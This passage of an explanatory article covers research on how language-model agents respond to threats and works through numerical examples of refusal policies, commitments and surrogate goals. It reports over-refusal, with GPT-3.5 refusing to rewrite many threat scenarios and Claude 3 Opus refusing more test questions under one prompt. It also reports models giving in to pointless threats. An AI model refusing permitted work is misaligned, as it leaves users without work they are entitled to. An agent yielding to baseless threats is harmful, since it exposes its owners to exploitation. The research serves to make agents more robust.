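Fine-tuning and the three-step method barely changed the answers to real threats and had little or no effect on scores in tests of general ability. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of those tests, apparently because it refused more questions. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the three-step method overall because it had the fewest side effects. But it worked badly with GPT-3.5. The model refused to rewrite so many threats that the researchers had results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

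The experiment covered only the target's side. No agent chose which threat to make, so it is unknown whether real threateners would switch to burning money or believe that the target cared. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer hostile advertisements with its own. The models are also several generations old.

A preliminary finding, more worrying for anyone using such agents, is that even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones until the researchers told them not to. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that pointless threats are rare in training text. A character in a story who threatens to bake nine very salty loaves unless he gets $100 probably has a reason to think the threat will work. Someone threatening a model like this would not need to seem mad, or even to threaten anything harmful.

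Work on newer models has only begun. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions initial tests of whether models make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements, and describes progress as limited by how few people work on the subject.

### Refusing to give in

If everyone knows that a target never gives in to threats, a sane rival has nothing to gain by acting mad. Some language models may already be targets of this kind, since a few seemed inclined never to give in during Oesterheld and colleagues' preliminary tests.

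The policy harms the target when rivals really are irrational. Suppose a target faces 100 rivals who can each prove they are bound to carry out their threat. If the target gives in, it loses 10 and the rival gains 10. If the rival punishes the target, the target loses 100 and the rival loses 30. Ninety-five of the rivals are rational and make threats only if they expect to gain. The other five threaten and punish regardless.

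| Target's policy, known in advance | Rivals who threaten | Target's total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always give in | 100 | 1,000 |
| Never give in | 5 | 500 |
| Give in slightly less than 75% of the time | 5 | About 163 |

The last row applies the idea behind Yudkowsky's rule. If the target gives in exactly 75 per cent of the time, a sane rival breaks even by making threats, because it gains 0.75 × 10 and loses 0.25 × 30. If the target gives in slightly less often, a sane rival loses on average by threatening, but the target still avoids most of the punishment from the five irrational rivals. To find the right percentage, the target has to know how much its rivals lose by punishing it. If it knows nothing about their payoffs, the LessWrong post advises it not to give in at all.

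In this example, never giving in is better than always giving in as long as fewer than 10 per cent of rivals are irrational. If the target lost 10,000 when punished, as it might in a nuclear attack, the limit would be 0.1 per cent.

The order of events matters even more. If all 100 rivals had bound themselves before learning of the target's policy, the target would lose 10,000 by never giving in and 3,250 by giving in 75 per cent of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that threateners and targets face the same choice, because each gains by committing first, the target to its refusal and the threatener to its threat.

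The target would lose least by giving in only to the five irrational rivals, for a total loss of 50. But if rivals knew about this exception, the other 95 would try to look irrational. Another commenter illustrates the problem with a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards the car. The driver should obviously swerve, which gives an opponent a reason to look like a boulder. A defender of the policy replies that one should swerve for natural boulders but not for boulders that someone created to make people swerve. To follow this advice, a target would have to know whether its opponent is irrational and, if so, why.

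An opponent can also negotiate through a representative who is unable to concede, instead of giving up its own ability to do so. A third commenter compares this to a company whose customer service staff have no authority to offer a refund. An AI agent with a fixed minimum price could serve the same purpose, and a buyer who treats that limit as a given rewards the owner for setting it.

A target that ignores threats must also be able to recognise them. A bank that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage is not making a threat in this sense, because repossession would then be in the bank's own interest. Baumann thinks it is quite difficult for an AI to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, and an agent that refuses too much will lose good deals.

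Baumann also warns that threateners might punish a target to discourage it from adopting a policy of refusal, and would aim the punishment at something it really values. He therefore suggests adopting a surrogate goal before the policy. If the five irrational rivals in the example then burned their own money instead of attacking, the target could refuse every time without being harmed. But a fanatic who simply wants to hurt the target would have no interest in burning money.
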